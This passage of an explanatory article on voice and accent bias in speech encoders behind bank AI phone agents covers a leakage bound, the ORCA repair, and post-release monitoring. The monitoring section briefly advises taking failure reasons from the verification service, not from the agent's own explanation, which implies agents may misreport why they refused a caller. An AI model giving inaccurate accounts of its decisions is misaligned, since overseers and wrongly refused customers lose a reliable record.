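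The paper's theory explains how such gaps could arise. Suppose the encoder represents meaning along one direction and accent along another. If the two directions are at right angles, accent doesn't affect a simple readout of meaning, but if they are 60 degrees apart, half of any difference in accent shows up in the readout, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

Real encoders use many directions for each, and Shamsaie and Modarressi compare eight. They define leakage as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. They then prove a lower bound on disparity, meaning the difference between two groups' average readouts:

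average squared disparity ≥ r² × d² × leakage ÷ 8

d is the distance between the two groups' voices, and r is how much the readout relies on the meaning directions, where 1 is entirely. The average is over random readouts and random voice differences. The result follows because, on average, the share of the squared voice difference that falls within the eight meaning directions equals the leakage, and a random readout of those directions picks up one eighth of that share. Anything else the readout uses can only add to the total.

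For Whisper, with leakage of 0.51 and r = 1, the bound is 0.064 × d², so the typical disparity is about a quarter of the distance between the voices. A second bound concerns two groups that differ along the voice direction closest to meaning. If the overlap there is large enough, every readout that relies heavily on the matching meaning direction must treat the groups differently. The overlap was large enough for r = 0.9 in all ten open encoders in the study.

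The bounds cover only simple linear readouts and assume that meaning, voice and style add together without interacting. A language model deciding whether to accept Margaret is much more complicated. Leakage and measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten encoders, but this partly follows from the mathematics, since the first bound is exact when r is 1. The encoders ranked in nearly the same order on real recordings, which is more persuasive evidence.

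The repair, called ORCA, is a small network placed after the encoder. It learns to recognise the sentence, the voice and the style separately, and training penalises overlap between the three. Every training batch contains equal numbers of all 24 voices. ORCA cut leakage from 0.51 to 0.11 for Whisper and from 0.29 to 0.08 for WavLM, another encoder. It also reduced the gap between accents in how well the encoder preserved meaning, from 0.089 to 0.031 for Whisper and from 0.041 to 0.019 for WavLM.

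The share of words WavLM got wrong on real speech also fell, from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served. Without the equal mix of voices, leakage stayed almost as low, at 0.10, but the gap in preserving meaning was 0.029 instead of 0.019. Separating meaning from voice was therefore only part of what made the encoder fairer.

Shamsaie and Modarressi couldn't repair the commercial systems because their internals are private. All the test voices came from one Google product, so some gaps may reflect how that product imitates accents.

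ORCA could help an agent understand Okafor's cousin, but it wouldn't protect Margaret. Like Fair-Gate, it separates information about the voice instead of deleting it, and WavLM distinguished voices slightly better with ORCA than without it. So an agent could still notice that Margaret's voice is low and compare it with her title.

### Monitoring after release

A bank has to repeat its paired test whenever the vendor updates the model, because the direction of bias can change. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap.

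Live calls need a different method because the record can look the same whether the agent refused a customer or a thief. After each failed check, the bank can message the account holder at their registered phone or address to ask whether they called. If they did, the refusal was probably a mistake; otherwise, the bank probably stopped an impostor. The bank should also log pauses, extra checks and abandoned calls, and take the reason for each failure from the verification service (for example, "no approval received") rather than from the agent's explanation.

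A bank can detect some unfairness without demographic data. Suppose 10,000 genuine customers each phone once a month and the agent wrongly stops 2% of their calls. If the errors fall at random, about 15 customers will be stopped three or more times in a year. If the overall rate is still 2% but 1% of customers are stopped on 90% of their calls, as in the earlier example, about 103 will. The overall error rate can't reveal this difference, so the bank should count repeat failures per customer and contact the people affected.

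The bank can start comparing groups using the titles and birth dates it already holds. These records won't identify women with low voices, trans customers or people with a Nigerian accent. Guessing from surnames or voices would mislabel many of the customers the bank most needs to count, just as Citi's surname rule mislabeled people called Bryan.

A voluntary survey needs far less data. The bank could invite 500 customers whom it had wrongly refused and 500 whom it had accepted, and ask whether strangers on the phone often mistake their sex, age or origin. Suppose 50 of the refused customers and 10 of the accepted ones say that people often mistake their sex. The odds are 50 to 450 in the first group and 10 to 490 in the second, a ratio of about 5.4. Because wrongful refusals are rare, this ratio means that the agent wrongly refuses such customers roughly five times as often as others. Angry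 customers may be keener to reply, so the bank should follow up with those who don't reply. An outside researcher can keep the answers out of customers' files by holding them separately and reporting only totals.

Complaints will reveal some cases that these figures miss, but only if refused customers can complain. First Direct told Mr N that it couldn't deal with his complaint because it hadn't verified him. A bank can accept a complaint about a failed check from anyone, investigate it using the call record, and reply to the address on file without revealing anything about the account to the caller.
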